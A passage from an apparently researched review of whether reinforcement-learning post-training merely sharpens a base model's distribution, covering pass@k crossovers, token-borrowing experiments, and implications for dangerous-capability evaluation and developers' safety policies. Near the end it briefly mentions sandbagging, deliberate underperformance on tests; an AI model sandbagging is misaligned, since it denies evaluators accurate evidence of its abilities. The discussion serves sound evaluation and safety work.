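| 300 steps | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 steps | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Pass@256 fell even on the training problems. This could not happen at the theoretical optimum of reward training with a KL penalty, but this run had no such penalty. Five other training algorithms gave similar results after a comparable amount of training.

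A higher curve shows that the base model solves more problems than the trained model, but not that it solves the same ones the trained model does. Yue and colleagues therefore also compared which problems each model solved. On AIME 2024, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems, including all 19 that the trained model solved. In a sample of programming problems, the base model solved 19 of the 20 that the trained model solved. This comparison supports the coverage claim more directly than the crossing curves do.

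Another experiment by Yue and colleagues is relevant to the token-level version of the power claim. If training had only raised every next-token distribution to a power α and renormalized it, sampling the trained model at temperature α would restore the base model exactly. Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's. Its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's, so training did more than lower the token temperature. The test does not rule out a power applied to the distribution over whole responses, because changing the token temperature generally cannot undo one.

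Some of the published crossovers may not be real. In *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real*, Yang (2026) developed a test that requires the trained model to be significantly ahead at some k and significantly behind at a larger one. Of nine public RLVR models tested with limits of 3,000 to 16,000 tokens, only one passed, and only narrowly. None passed after correcting for multiple comparisons. Four of the nine came from the model family that Yue and colleagues had used in mathematics.

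Token limits were part of the problem, because base models tend to write longer responses and hit the limit more often. With a limit of about 8,000 tokens, the base model for DeepScaleR-1.5B hit it in 30.6% of responses, compared with 12.2% for DeepScaleR itself. The two models showed no crossing at this limit, a crossing without statistical support at 16,000 tokens, and a statistically supported one at 32,000.

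Yang then tested four trained models on 1,060 new competition problems with the longest limit. The two models with 1.5 billion parameters fell behind their base model between about 10 and 60 attempts. Yang found no supported loss for the two 7-billion-parameter models at up to 128 attempts. In separate training runs from one small base model, all four GRPO variants fell behind at about 200 attempts and were still behind at 4,096. Supervised fine-tuning stayed ahead of the base model throughout.

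### Problems that become unsolvable

The losses came from a small group of problems. Yang found that 2% to 3% of the problems the base model could solve became practically unsolvable after training, while others of similar difficulty became several times easier. For example, the base model solved each of two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After training, the model solved one of them 105 times and never solved the other. On the lost problems, the trained model usually completed its reasoning and gave the same wrong answer each time, often the base model's most common error.

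Yang uses this divergence to argue that a problem's success rate before training doesn't determine its success rate afterwards. The power claim doesn't imply that it does, although sharpening is commonly pictured that way. Suppose that, on each of two problems, a single correct response has probability 0.11. On the first, 89 wrong responses have probability 0.01 each. On the second, one wrong response has probability 0.30 and 59 have 0.01 each. With α = 4, the success rate rises to 99% on the first problem and falls to 2% on the second. On problems like the second, a power would produce a collapse onto the base model's most likely error, but other kinds of training could cause one too.

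*Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (Oh, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) found the same polarization in agents that use tools over several turns. It compared 14 base models with their published post-trained versions on three benchmarks, with 128 attempts per task. For the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model on WebShop, a simulated shopping task, the share of tasks solved in some attempts but not others fell from 87.6% to 30.0%. The share solved every time rose from 0% to 26.0%, and the share never solved rose from 12.4% to 44.0%.

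They summarize how much a model gains from repeated attempts by comparing pass@K with the average of pass@k over all smaller k. If $P_k$ stands for pass@k and $\bar{P}$ for that average, the measure is

$$S(K) = \frac{P_K - \bar{P}}{1 - P_1}.$$

The "sharpening tax" is the base model's S(K) minus the post-trained model's. With K = 128, it was positive in 36 of the 42 combinations of model and benchmark.

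The tax can be positive even when the tuned model loses no coverage. If a base model solves each task 5% of the time and its tuned version 50% of the time, both solve nearly everything within 128 attempts. The tax is still about 0.14, because the tuned model needs fewer attempts. Oh and colleagues therefore separate faster success from lost coverage. Coverage did fall on WebShop, where the base model solved over 85% of tasks at least once and the post-trained model solved only 56%.

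These results concern post-training as a whole, which can include supervised and preference tuning, so they do not isolate the effect of RLVR. The base models also used a simple set of instructions and more lenient handling of tool calls, while the post-trained models did not. The study measures success rates and coverage but does not compare response probabilities, so it does not test the power claim directly.

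### Evidence that training widens coverage

In other experiments, reinforcement learning increased coverage. Liu and colleagues (2025) reported that prolonged training let a model solve problems that its base model could not, mainly where the base model had done poorly. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, found both patterns after training on mathematics. The most common result was higher pass@1 with lower pass@1024. But on BoxNet, a planning task that the base model rarely solved, training Qwen3-14B-Base raised single-response accuracy from 3.8% to 9.9% and the share of problems solved within 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%.

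Experiments with artificial tasks can control what the model knew beforehand. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) taught a model to predict the outputs of individual string functions. After reinforcement learning on combinations of these functions, the model could handle combinations it had not seen, including longer ones. The skill also transferred to a different task whose basic operations the model already knew. Neither next-token training on the same data nor reinforcement learning on single functions alone had any of these effects.

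*RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* describes a similar result for a model that rewrites strings of symbols. After training that rewarded only the final answer, the model solved new problems that the pretrained model rarely solved even with far more attempts. This result does not always replicate. In *Select and Improve* (2026), a model learned to solve longer chains of arithmetic problems only if its supervised tuning had already included short chains. Without them, reinforcement learning did not improve the model's performance, even though the model could do each step.

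Yuan and colleagues argue that the pass@k evidence for sharpening holds only on tasks where the base model already does well. Coverage has little room to grow on these tasks, but it falls with every problem the model can no longer solve after training. The other studies partly support this explanation, since most of the reported gains in coverage come from tasks that the base model rarely solves.

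Defenders of the sharpening view can answer that the starting model may already combine the two functions, but only rarely. If a model knows both functions but tries to combine them in only one attempt in 10,000, it has about a 10% chance of doing so in 1,024 attempts. Training that makes the combination routine would look like a new skill at any practical k. Prolonged training also does not prevent losses elsewhere. Liu and colleagues' model, ProRL-1.5B, was one of the two small models that fell behind their base model in Yang's test on competition mathematics.

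Cheng and colleagues explain both patterns as changes in how often a model uses each solution strategy. For each of 240 questions, they compared 16 responses from before training with 16 from after. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, yet 12.7% of the trained model's responses used a strategy absent from the base model's 16. Those strategies need not be new, since a strategy that the base model uses 5% of the time has about a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 responses. In their account, coverage grows when training favours a rare strategy required for a task, and shrinks when training suppresses one. Neither change requires the model to invent a strategy. But if training makes a rare strategy more likely than a common one, it reverses their order, which raising the strategies' probabilities to a power above one cannot do.

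## Changes that reorder the base model's preferences

Raising probabilities to a positive power preserves their order. So if even one pair of responses to a prompt changes order between the starting model p and the tuned model q, then q is not an exact positive power of p for that prompt. The reversal does not show how far q is from such a power, because two responses with nearly equal probabilities can switch order while most others stay close to the power relationship.

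### Why a reversed pair of tokens says less

Token-level cooling never changes the ranking of two next tokens, so it cannot explain a reversal between them, but a power distribution over whole responses can. In the four-response example, the power distribution at α = 2 raised the less probable first token from 0.40 to 0.571, making it the more probable one. In the chess results, a reversal between moves likewise did not rule out a power distribution over whole traces, because each move's probability was a sum over many traces.

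The comparison formula from Tomihari and Sato gives the general condition. If token a is less probable than token b, the power distribution for α above 1 nevertheless puts a first when

$$(\alpha-1)\,\big[H_\alpha(q_b) - H_\alpha(q_a)\big] > \alpha \log\frac{p(b)}{p(a)},$$

where $q_a$ and $q_b$ are here the base model's distributions over everything that may follow each token. Suppose a has probability 0.04 and b has 0.96. At α = 4, the text after a must have a Rényi entropy about 4.2 nats lower than the text after b. Over a thousand tokens, that is a difference of only 0.004 nats per token.

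Some token reversals are harder to explain as the effect of a power distribution. A power above one can reverse the base model's ranking of two tokens only in favour of the token with more concentrated continuations, and it cannot do so at the last position of a fixed-length response. It must also sharpen the text that follows, because after any prefix, the power distribution over continuations is the base model's distribution raised to the same α and renormalized. A large α should therefore have a noticeable effect wherever the base model is uncertain.

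### Borrowing tokens from the trained model

Zhang and colleagues, whose power-sampling test gave no consistent gain on AIME, also measured how much of the gain from RLVR depends on reversed tokens. They ran Qwen3-4B-Base and its GRPO-trained counterpart on the same text and sampled the next token from the base model at a temperature of 0.6 whenever the two models had the same top token. Where the top tokens differed, they used the trained model's, which training had moved ahead of the base model's top token.

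The table gives accuracy in percent on 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, with 16 responses per problem:

| Method | pass@1 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0 | 30.0 |
| Base model, forced to begin with "Alright" | 13.2 | 35.0 |
| The same, with the base model's top token at disagreements | 14.7 | 36.7 |
| Trained model's top token at disagreements | 18.4 | 43.3 |
| Trained model | 19.3 | 40.0 |

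Borrowing about 4% of the tokens recovered 90.5% of the gain in single-response accuracy, with a 95% interval of 77% to 109%. On MATH-500, the same procedure recovered 87% to 107% of the gain for three pairs of models.

A small share of tokens can still have a large effect, because the base model continues from each borrowed token. Responses contained about 250 borrowed tokens each. The average response length rose from 3,248 tokens for the base model alone to 6,217 with the borrowed tokens, close to the trained model's 6,504.

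The first borrowed token was always "Alright", and it usually replaced "To" or "Assistant". Forcing the base model to begin with this word, with no further help, recovered 35% of the gain. That share is uncertain because the base model's accuracy varied from about 8.2% to 10.3% between runs. A longer opening, "Alright, I", did no better.

After the same opening, the later borrowed tokens added 5.2 points. When the program applied the same disagreement rule but used the base model's own top token, as extreme cooling would, it gained only 1.5 points (third row of the table). That much came from committing to one token instead of sampling, so most of the later gain depended on choosing tokens that the base model ranked lower.

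### What the later tokens do

One AIME problem asks how many pairs of integers satisfy an equation. In a response generated by the base model with some tokens taken from the trained model, the initial count was 51 solutions of one kind and 67 of another, for a total of 118. The base model's most likely next token would then have started a new section, but the trained model's was "Wait". The base model generated most of the check that followed, which found one pair that had been counted twice and gave the correct answer, 117. The base model had not reached this answer in 16 attempts on its own.

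Zhang and colleagues tested whether simple rules could produce the same benefit. When they forced the base model to write "Wait" whenever it was about to start a section after a formula, its accuracy fell to 4.5%. A similar rule for "Re", as in "Re-examining", reduced it to 4.3%, and both rules together reduced it to 2.3%. Raising the score of "Re" without forcing it didn't improve accuracy either.

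On problems where the base model had failed all 16 times, the successful responses with borrowed tokens contained 9,099 replacements that altered the text. About three quarters were ordinary changes of wording, and only 2.1% were opening or pause words. A well-placed pause word did not always help. On a geometry problem, "Wait" introduced a correct doubt about an assumption, but the response kept the assumption and gave a wrong answer.

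Base-model entropy makes it comparatively easy to find the positions where the models differ. The 10% of positions with the largest difference between the two distributions had higher entropy than other positions about 95% of the time. But entropy does not indicate which token would be better.

### Keeping accuracy without losing diversity

Training also made the responses more alike. Among 16 responses to a problem, the base model produced 15.6 different openings on average, and the trained model produced 3.2. Responses with borrowed tokens had 9.7.

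With 256 attempts per problem, the trained model solved 61.4% of the AIME problems, the base model 61.6%, and token borrowing 67.5%. The 95% interval for token borrowing's lead over the trained model is 0.8 to 11.0 points, but the interval for its lead over the base model includes zero. Token borrowing also used more computation for the same number of attempts, because it ran both models at every token.

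Mixing whole responses from the two models gave about the same single-response accuracy as token borrowing, but a lower pass@256. When 92% of the responses came from the trained model and the rest from the base model, single-response accuracy was 19.0% and pass@256 was 61.5%.

Reordering and concentration therefore seem partly separable. Token borrowing keeps the trained model's reversals but samples from the base model elsewhere. This discards much of the concentration that training added, with little loss of accuracy. The result does not prove that lost diversity caused the trained model's lower coverage, or that the base model could not have produced the hybrid's solutions.

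### Swapping tokens in both directions

*Sparse but Critical* swapped tokens in both directions between Qwen2.5-32B and two RLVR versions of it, wherever the two models' next-token distributions differed by more than a set threshold. On AIME 2024, inserting about 38 tokens per response from the more conservatively trained version raised the base model's accuracy from 8% to 25%. Inserting about 29 base-model tokens into that version's responses lowered its accuracy back to 8%. The inserted tokens were mostly plausible in context. The other version, which was trained less conservatively and scored 45%, required more swaps, with 280 tokens to recover its gain and 173 to erase it.

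At strongly changed positions, the trained model's top token was among the base model's top three more than 80% of the time for the freer version and more than 90% of the time for the other. In about 30% of cases, it was already the base model's top token.

*Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (Akgül, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in four other pairs of models. Training changed the top token at 1% to 4% of positions, and the new top token had an average rank of just over 2 in the base model. Only 0.01% to 0.12% of positions had a new top token from outside the base model's top five.

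They also report that replacing the base model's token with the trained model's wherever the two disagree reproduces the trained model's accuracy. With greedy decoding this must happen, because the procedure produces the trained model's response. A more informative test used the trained model's token wherever the base model's entropy was high, without checking for disagreement. This matched the trained model's accuracy for one pair of models and improved on the base model's for the others.

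### When two tokens are nearly enough

*Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (Wang, Dravid and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger effect from openings. Using 30 problems without their correct answers, the researchers searched for short openings that were already fairly likely under the base model and that led its sampled answers to agree. For Olmo-3-7B, the best opening was a full stop and two line breaks followed by "Okay". Starting every response this way raised MATH-500 accuracy from 42% to 78%, compared with 75% for the version trained with reinforcement learning. For Qwen3-14B, "Alright" and a comma raised accuracy from 72% to 87%.

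Reinforcement learning made the same openings common. In Wang and colleagues' own training runs, Olmo's opening rose in probability from 0.14 to 0.65, and Qwen's from 0.04 to 0.58. The base and trained models' predictions differed most at the first two tokens and were similar afterwards.

A power distribution could in principle produce the change in the opening. For Qwen at α = 4, if all other openings count as one alternative, the text after "Alright" would need a Rényi entropy about 4.3 nats lower than the text after the other openings. But an exponent of 4 would also sharpen the rest of the response, which is hard to reconcile with the similar predictions after the opening. A much smaller exponent would fit those predictions better, but would need a far larger entropy difference to make the opening so common.

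Longer answers did not fully explain the effect, since some openings led to responses about twice as long as those after Olmo's "Okay" but scored below the base model without any fixed opening. Where "Okay" was inserted also mattered. In a separate test, inserting it at the start of the first or second paragraph gave 69% to 71% accuracy, while inserting it at the start of a later one gave 23% to 30%, below the 38% without it.

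Wang and colleagues traced the cue to the training data, where "Okay" opened 83% of the synthetic reasoning traces in a late stage of Olmo's pretraining. They replaced the word with "chicken" throughout that data and repeated the stage on a smaller scale. Starting responses with "Chicken" then gave 37% accuracy on MATH-500, up from 2% without the edit, so the cue worked because of the text that followed it in training rather than its meaning.

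It is not clear why one opening had a much larger effect here than in Zhang and colleagues' test. The models, training problems and prompts differed, and Wang and colleagues allowed responses almost four times as long. They found no effective opening for Llama-3.1-8B.

### Chat format, tone and following instructions

Work on chat models first drew attention to the idea that tuning changes only a few tokens. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) took responses from Llama-2-7B-chat and checked how the base model ranked each token. The base model ranked 77.7% of the tokens first and 92.2% among its top three. Across three pairs of models, 5% to 7% of tokens fell outside the top three. Many of these set the tone or structure of a reply, such as "Thank", "However" and "Here", or belonged to refusals and warnings. Factual content mostly came from tokens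 that both models ranked first.

A few tokens from outside the base model's top three choices can make a reply very improbable under that model. Each such token has a probability of at most one quarter, so 15 of them in a 300-token reply limit the reply's base probability to about one in a billion, even if every other token were certain. A user would almost never get that exact reply by ordinary sampling from the base model, although the base model would have chosen most of its words.

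*The Imitation Game* (2026) applied the same rank test to models trained on reasoning data and reports that supervised fine-tuning changed the base model's preferences more than GRPO did. After supervised fine-tuning, the model's top token was also the base model's first choice at 78.9% of positions and fell outside the base model's top three at 5.5%. For GRPO, the figures were 95.1% and 0.2%. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on responses it did not generate, which may be why it favours more tokens that the base model would seldom choose.

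Chat tuning also concentrates probability. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured the effective number of plausible next tokens, which is the exponential of the average entropy per token. Tuning reduced it by a factor of two to five overall, and sometimes from about 12 to 1.2 at the start of a response. This drop alone does not show that tuning sharpened the base model's distribution, because entropy does not depend on which tokens gained probability. If tuning replaces ten equally likely openings with a single new one, entropy falls even though the model's preferences have been reordered.

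The likelihood results on IFEval also suggest reordering. The base model tended to favour responses that ignore the instructions, and a power above one would have strengthened that tendency instead of reversing it.

### Refusals and self-description

Safety tuning can turn refusal from a rare response into the usual one, often by changing how a reply begins. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) found that tuned Llama and Gemma models differed from their base models mainly in the first few tokens of replies to harmful requests. A base model is likely to continue safely if its reply starts with a refusal, since refusals usually continue that way in ordinary text.

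In Wang and colleagues' tests, an apologetic opening made untuned Olmo refuse both harmful and harmless requests. The opening that had improved its performance on mathematics made it refuse more selectively, and more like the tuned versions.

Some newer methods change more than the opening tokens of a response. *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* (2025) found that preference training changed mainly the first few tokens, while supervised fine-tuning on augmented data changed later tokens more evenly. *SAVeR²* (2026), which trains models to reason about safety, reports that the trained model differs greatly from the base model throughout its responses to safety prompts but differs little on general prompts.

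A rare kind of response can become the most common kind even when the ranking of individual responses stays the same. None of these studies tested how models describe themselves, but suppose a base model, when asked who it is, gives one sentence about being an AI assistant with probability 1% and 9,900 different human biographies with probability 0.01% each. At α = 4, the power distribution gives the assistant sentence more than 99.9% of the probability, because it was already the most likely single response.

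A stock refusal could gain probability in the same way, because it has few wordings while a helpful answer has many. The evidence from refusals would therefore count against a power distribution only if researchers compared individual refusals with individual answers. A single exponent would also make stock refusals to harmless requests more likely wherever they were already the most likely single responses, but useful safety tuning has to make them less likely there.

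### Pairs of whole responses

Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, made this kind of comparison for preference tuning. They tracked pairs of responses that people had already compared and checked which one the model considered more probable. If a share v of raters prefers response a to response b, ideal training gives

$$\log\frac{q(a)}{q(b)} = \log\frac{p(a)}{p(b)} + \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{v}{1-v},$$

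where β sets how strongly training holds the model to its starting point. The preferred response gets a fixed bonus, whereas a power would multiply the existing gap.

If 80% of raters prefer response a to response b and β = 0.1, the bonus for a is about 13.9 nats. Response a overtakes b if it started less than 13.9 nats behind. If it started 20 nats behind, even ideal training leaves the worse response, b, ahead. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) also points this out.

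Reversals were rare when Chen and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model with direct preference optimization. At the point where its loss on held-out data was lowest, training had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the starting model had ranked wrongly. The loss on a pair can fall a long way without changing which response the model ranks higher. If β = 0.1 and the preferred response's log-probability starts 20 nats below the other's, the loss must drop from 0.69 to 0.13 before the model ranks the preferred response higher.

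These results partly support both sides. Any pair that changed order shows that the tuned model's distribution for that prompt is not an exact power of the base model's, but most wrongly ordered pairs kept their order. Because the pairs came from a fixed dataset, they provide little evidence about the replies a tuned model usually writes.

### Selecting a mode that already exists

Defenders of the sharpening view can reply that a few changed tokens may select a way of responding that the base model already has. Lin and colleagues tested this for chat by giving untuned models a system prompt and three worked examples in the style of an assistant. On 1,000 varied requests, the best untuned models matched or surpassed versions trained with supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning from human feedback.

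Yang and colleagues got a similar effect by inserting single words. They had the untuned Llama-3-70B write most of each response and took a word from the much smaller Llama-3-8B-Instruct wherever the large model gave no word a high probability. Most of these words came early, and the large model's output then became less varied, much as it does after tuning. This suggests the less varied style was already available in the base model.

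The reply can be made precise by treating the base model as a mixture of modes, such as working carefully or answering at once. If $w_m$ is the probability of mode m, then

$$p(y) = \sum_m w_m\, p(y \mid m).$$

Suppose that each response belongs to one mode and that tuning changes only the mode weights, from $w_m$ to $w'_m$. This multiplies the probability of every response in mode m by $w'_m/w_m$. On a plot of tuned against starting log-probabilities, the responses in each mode form a line with slope 1, and the lines have different heights. A power distribution would put all the responses on one line with slope α.

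For example, suppose the base model gives two careful responses probabilities of 3% and 1%, and a hasty response 96%. If tuning raises the careful mode's total from 4% to 58%, the careful responses rise to 43.5% and 14.5%, and the hasty one falls to 42%. The response that began at 3% is now more likely than the one that began at 96%, which can't happen when the base probabilities are raised to a positive power and renormalized. The ratio between the two careful responses is still 3 to 1. Sharpening with α = 4 would have changed that ratio to 81 to 1 and left the hasty response almost certain.

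Wang and colleagues' results fit this account well, because their trained models differed from the base models mainly in how often they used an effective opening. Prompts similarly change the weights of the model's modes by changing the text it conditions on, without raising the original distribution to a power. Success with a prompt or an opening is therefore good evidence that tuning elicited an existing ability, but not that the tuned model's distribution is a power of the base model's.

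The mode account is less complete for Zhang and colleagues' models. The opening of the response recovered about a third of the gain. Most of the rest depended on choices scattered through the response, which neither fixed rules nor the base model's top tokens reproduced. Many of these choices were among the base model's leading candidates, and it could continue well from them, but in this experiment only the trained model provided the information needed to select them at the right moments.

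## What power sampling implies for testing what a model can do

Zhang and colleagues' base model could often continue well from a token it would not have chosen itself, so its ordinary test score understated what it could do with help. Capability elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can on a test, through better prompts, tools, further tuning or a different way of sampling. Unless memorized answers or lucky guesses inflate it, a test score is a lower bound on the model's ability, because a better method might raise it. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, argues that a capability claim that doesn't describe the elicitation is only a claim about one testing configuration.

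Developers also test for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to carry out serious cyberattacks, and choose safeguards partly on the results. They therefore need an upper bound on what the model can do. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* defines elicitation as a procedure for finding such a bound and describes two purposes for it. One is to bound what people could get from a model by fine-tuning it or connecting it to tools. The other is to bound the dangerous behaviour that inputs in normal use might trigger. Sampling strategy matters mainly for the first purpose, because a person has to choose the strategy.

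### One model, several scores

Suppose a test has two tasks, and the model has eight possible responses to each. One response has probability 0.30 and the other seven have 0.10 each. On task A the most likely response is correct, and on task B one of the other seven is. If each response is a single token, token-level cooling and the power distribution are the same, and the scores are easy to work out:

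| Reported score | Task A | Task B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 30% | 10% | 20% |
| Temperature 1/4 | 92% | 1% | 47% |
| Most likely of 8 samples | 94% | 1% | 48% |
| pass@8 | 94% | 57% | 76% |

If stronger safeguards became mandatory at 40%, this model would reach half the threshold with ordinary sampling but exceed it with every other method.

Low temperature and likelihood ranking both raise the average score, but they almost eliminate the correct response on task B. An evaluator who switched to either method would report a better score and lose the evidence that the model can sometimes do task B. It is safer to run several methods, keep the best result for each task, and confirm it on fresh samples, because the highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high.

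Pass@8 shows what a user could obtain only if the user can recognize a correct response, for example by running the code.

The differences between sampling methods are hard to predict in real models. In the tests by Talwar and colleagues, switching from ordinary sampling to best-of-N by mean log-probability raised the untuned Qwen2.5-7B from 39.0% to 67.2% on MATH-500, but only from 28.6% to 32.2% on GPQA. A safety margin of 20 points above the ordinary score would have been too small for MATH-500 and much too large for GPQA. Trying the other methods is therefore better than adding a fixed margin, and lowering the temperature takes no extra computation.

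An average score does not determine pass@k either. The model's pass@16 would be almost 100% if it had a 39% chance on every problem, but only 39% if it always solved 39% of the problems and never solved the rest. The evaluator has to draw the extra responses to find out which case is closer to the truth.

### Larger budgets and repeated attempts

Frontier models now often work as agents that use tools over many steps, so evaluators also have to decide how long each run may last. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a UK AI Security Institute study, tested six Anthropic and OpenAI models released between May 2025 and March 2026. It set token limits well above the usual ones and allowed up to 999 submissions per run. In half of the runs, the model received feedback on whether each submission was correct.

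The table shows the average gain from the larger budget. The last column compares one long run with ten shorter runs that use the same number of tokens in total. The ten runs count as a success if any of them succeeds.

| Benchmark | Usual and tested token limits | Gain, in points | One run, then ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million, 10 million | 11.7 | 62.5%, 65.3% |
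| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000, 5 million | 11.9 | 41.7%, 60.6% |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million, 10 million | 1.3 | 65.7%, 72.0% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million, 30 million | 0.3 | 67.3%, 70.1% |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000, 10 million | 0.3 | 50.1%, 78.4% |

The FrontierMath gain was measured on only 12 problems and varied widely between models. The scoring was also generous. A run received credit if any of its submissions was correct, even when the model had no feedback, so these scores are closer to pass@k than to single-answer accuracy. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last submission in the runs without feedback, scores fell on most benchmarks.

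Feedback made the largest difference on Humanity's Last Exam, where repeated submissions added 25.2 points with feedback and 9.3 points without. Such feedback is realistic for code and formal proofs, which users can check automatically, but less so for open questions that need an expert's judgment.

The cybersecurity tests are the most relevant of these to dangerous capabilities. The institute had already run ten models on 71 capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must find a hidden piece of text by exploiting a weakness in a practice system. All ten were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens, so their final scores are lower bounds on what they can do.

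A fixed budget is sometimes better spent on one long run than on several short ones. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 did worse with ten short runs than with one long run. A pass@k curve made from short runs could therefore underrate a model that works best over long ones. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting scores over a range of budgets, stating the rules for submissions and feedback, and comparing models at equal budgets. Their study covers only released models, not base models, and does not test power sampling.

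### When sampling can stand in for training

On tasks that a model already partly solves, better sampling can reveal much of what training would add. When Karan and Du tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, low-temperature sampling alone recovered 67% of the gain from GRPO, and power sampling recovered 87%. An evaluator who tested only the base model with ordinary sampling would have badly underestimated what a modest amount of training could produce.

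On harder problems, however, power sampling did not close the gap between the base model and the trained one in AIME tests by Zhang and colleagues. Repeated attempts helped more, with the base model solving 30% of the problems at least once in 16 attempts. The trained model averaged 19% with one attempt, so someone who could check answers would have got more from the base model's 16 attempts. But the trained model solved 40% when it also had 16 attempts. For hard tasks, the evidence favours testing a trained model as well as drawing more samples from the base model.

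The power-sampling experiments by Karan and Du, Talwar and colleagues, and Zhang and colleagues used mathematics, programming, science questions and general requests. None tested dangerous capabilities, so applying the results to such capabilities is an inference. The tasks that concern safety evaluators are often long and close to the limit of what a model can do, which makes them more like AIME than MATH-500. If that comparison holds, power sampling would probably add little.

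Karan and Du's sampler would also be impractical for runs of millions of tokens, because the compute it needs grows roughly with the square of the response length. If the sampler revises commands that the agent has already carried out, the evaluator would first have to restore the computer to its earlier state.

An outside evaluator may not have the model's token probabilities, which power sampling and likelihood-ranked best-of-N require, but can still use pass@k and majority voting, which need only the finished answers.

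Whether to test the base model depends on who could obtain it. If a developer releases the weights, or someone steals them, other people can tune their own versions, and testers may learn little about those versions from testing the developer's tuned one. Users of a hosted chat product can normally use only the developer's tuned version.

### Missing abilities and unlikely ones

A model may fail a test because it lacks the ability or because tuning has made successful responses rare. Yang's *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* gives an example in which a base model solved an AIME problem in 14 of 128 attempts, and its trained version solved it in none of 128. At the 95% confidence level, that result is compatible with the trained version having a success rate as high as 2.3%. At that rate, a thousand attempts would almost certainly include a correct answer. Training made correct answers rarer,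 but the test cannot show that it removed the ability.

A high score after sharpening is good evidence that a model has an ability, but a low score is weak evidence that it lacks it. If tuning has made a wrong answer the most likely one, low temperature, likelihood ranking and power sampling all tend to favour that answer even more. The same problem would arise with sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on OpenAI's safety policy, notes that the company now lists sandbagging as a research category.

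How much information the evaluator had to supply is a better guide to whether the model already had an ability. In Wang and colleagues' tests, a short fixed opening nearly doubled Olmo-3-7B's MATH-500 score. That opening could not contain the solutions to 500 problems, so the ability must already have been in the weights. Fine-tuning on thousands of worked solutions could raise the score just as much by teaching the model something new. Comparing the model with its checkpoint from before tuning also helps, although usually only the developer can do this.

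Whether fine-tuning reveals an ability or creates it matters less for a model with public weights. If someone can cheaply fine-tune the model to do something dangerous, the risk is much the same either way.

### What developers and evaluators require

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) commits the company to publishing a risk report every three to six months that includes the results of capability evaluations. The policy contains no rule on elicitation, sampling strategy or base models.

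Anthropic's earlier versions were more specific. The original 2023 policy called for spending 1% of compute on elicitation and keeping a sixfold buffer between current models and the danger thresholds. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced these figures with a requirement to match the efforts it expected from potential adversaries and to estimate informally how much further scaling and research would improve performance. It explained that specific methods can become outdated and that the science of evaluation could not yet support a precise buffer.

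Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which is no longer in force, also required a full reassessment once six months of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation had accumulated. To keep its existing safeguards, the company had to show that a model was unlikely to reach a threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". It would be reasonable for that assessment to account for a new sampling method that anyone can run on public weights, although the policy does not mention one.

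General requirements leave more to evaluators' judgment, and evaluators can miss simple methods. Anthropic's record of policy updates (2026) includes an October 2024 admission that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques "such as best-of-N or chain-of-thought prompting". The company considered the risk that it had substantially underestimated its models' capabilities low and said it had begun tracking such gaps.

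OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* treats "any one-time capability elicitation" of a frontier model as a lower bound, according to the commentary on its rewrite. OpenAI (2026) says the framework is still the foundation of its work on the most serious risks. It has since added a separate document relating its practices to California's frontier AI law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

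If every score is a lower bound, a developer also needs a rule for inconclusive results. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, if the company could not show that a model was sufficiently below a threshold, it would act as though the model had passed it. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* reported that the company could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, then an upcoming model. Both companies asked whether they could exclude a capability, which is a stricter question than whether a test had demonstrated it.

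A sample safety framework on the website of METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, is more explicit about sampling. It allows evaluators to use consensus@k, a majority vote over k answers, and sets its thresholds conservatively. It also calls for trying several agent scaffolds (software that connects a model to its tools) to avoid underestimating the model. Voting is worth adding to an evaluation because it is simple and has often done about as well as power sampling on mathematics problems. It works only when different responses can reach the same short answer, so an automatic checker and repeated attempts are more useful for long programs or agent tasks.
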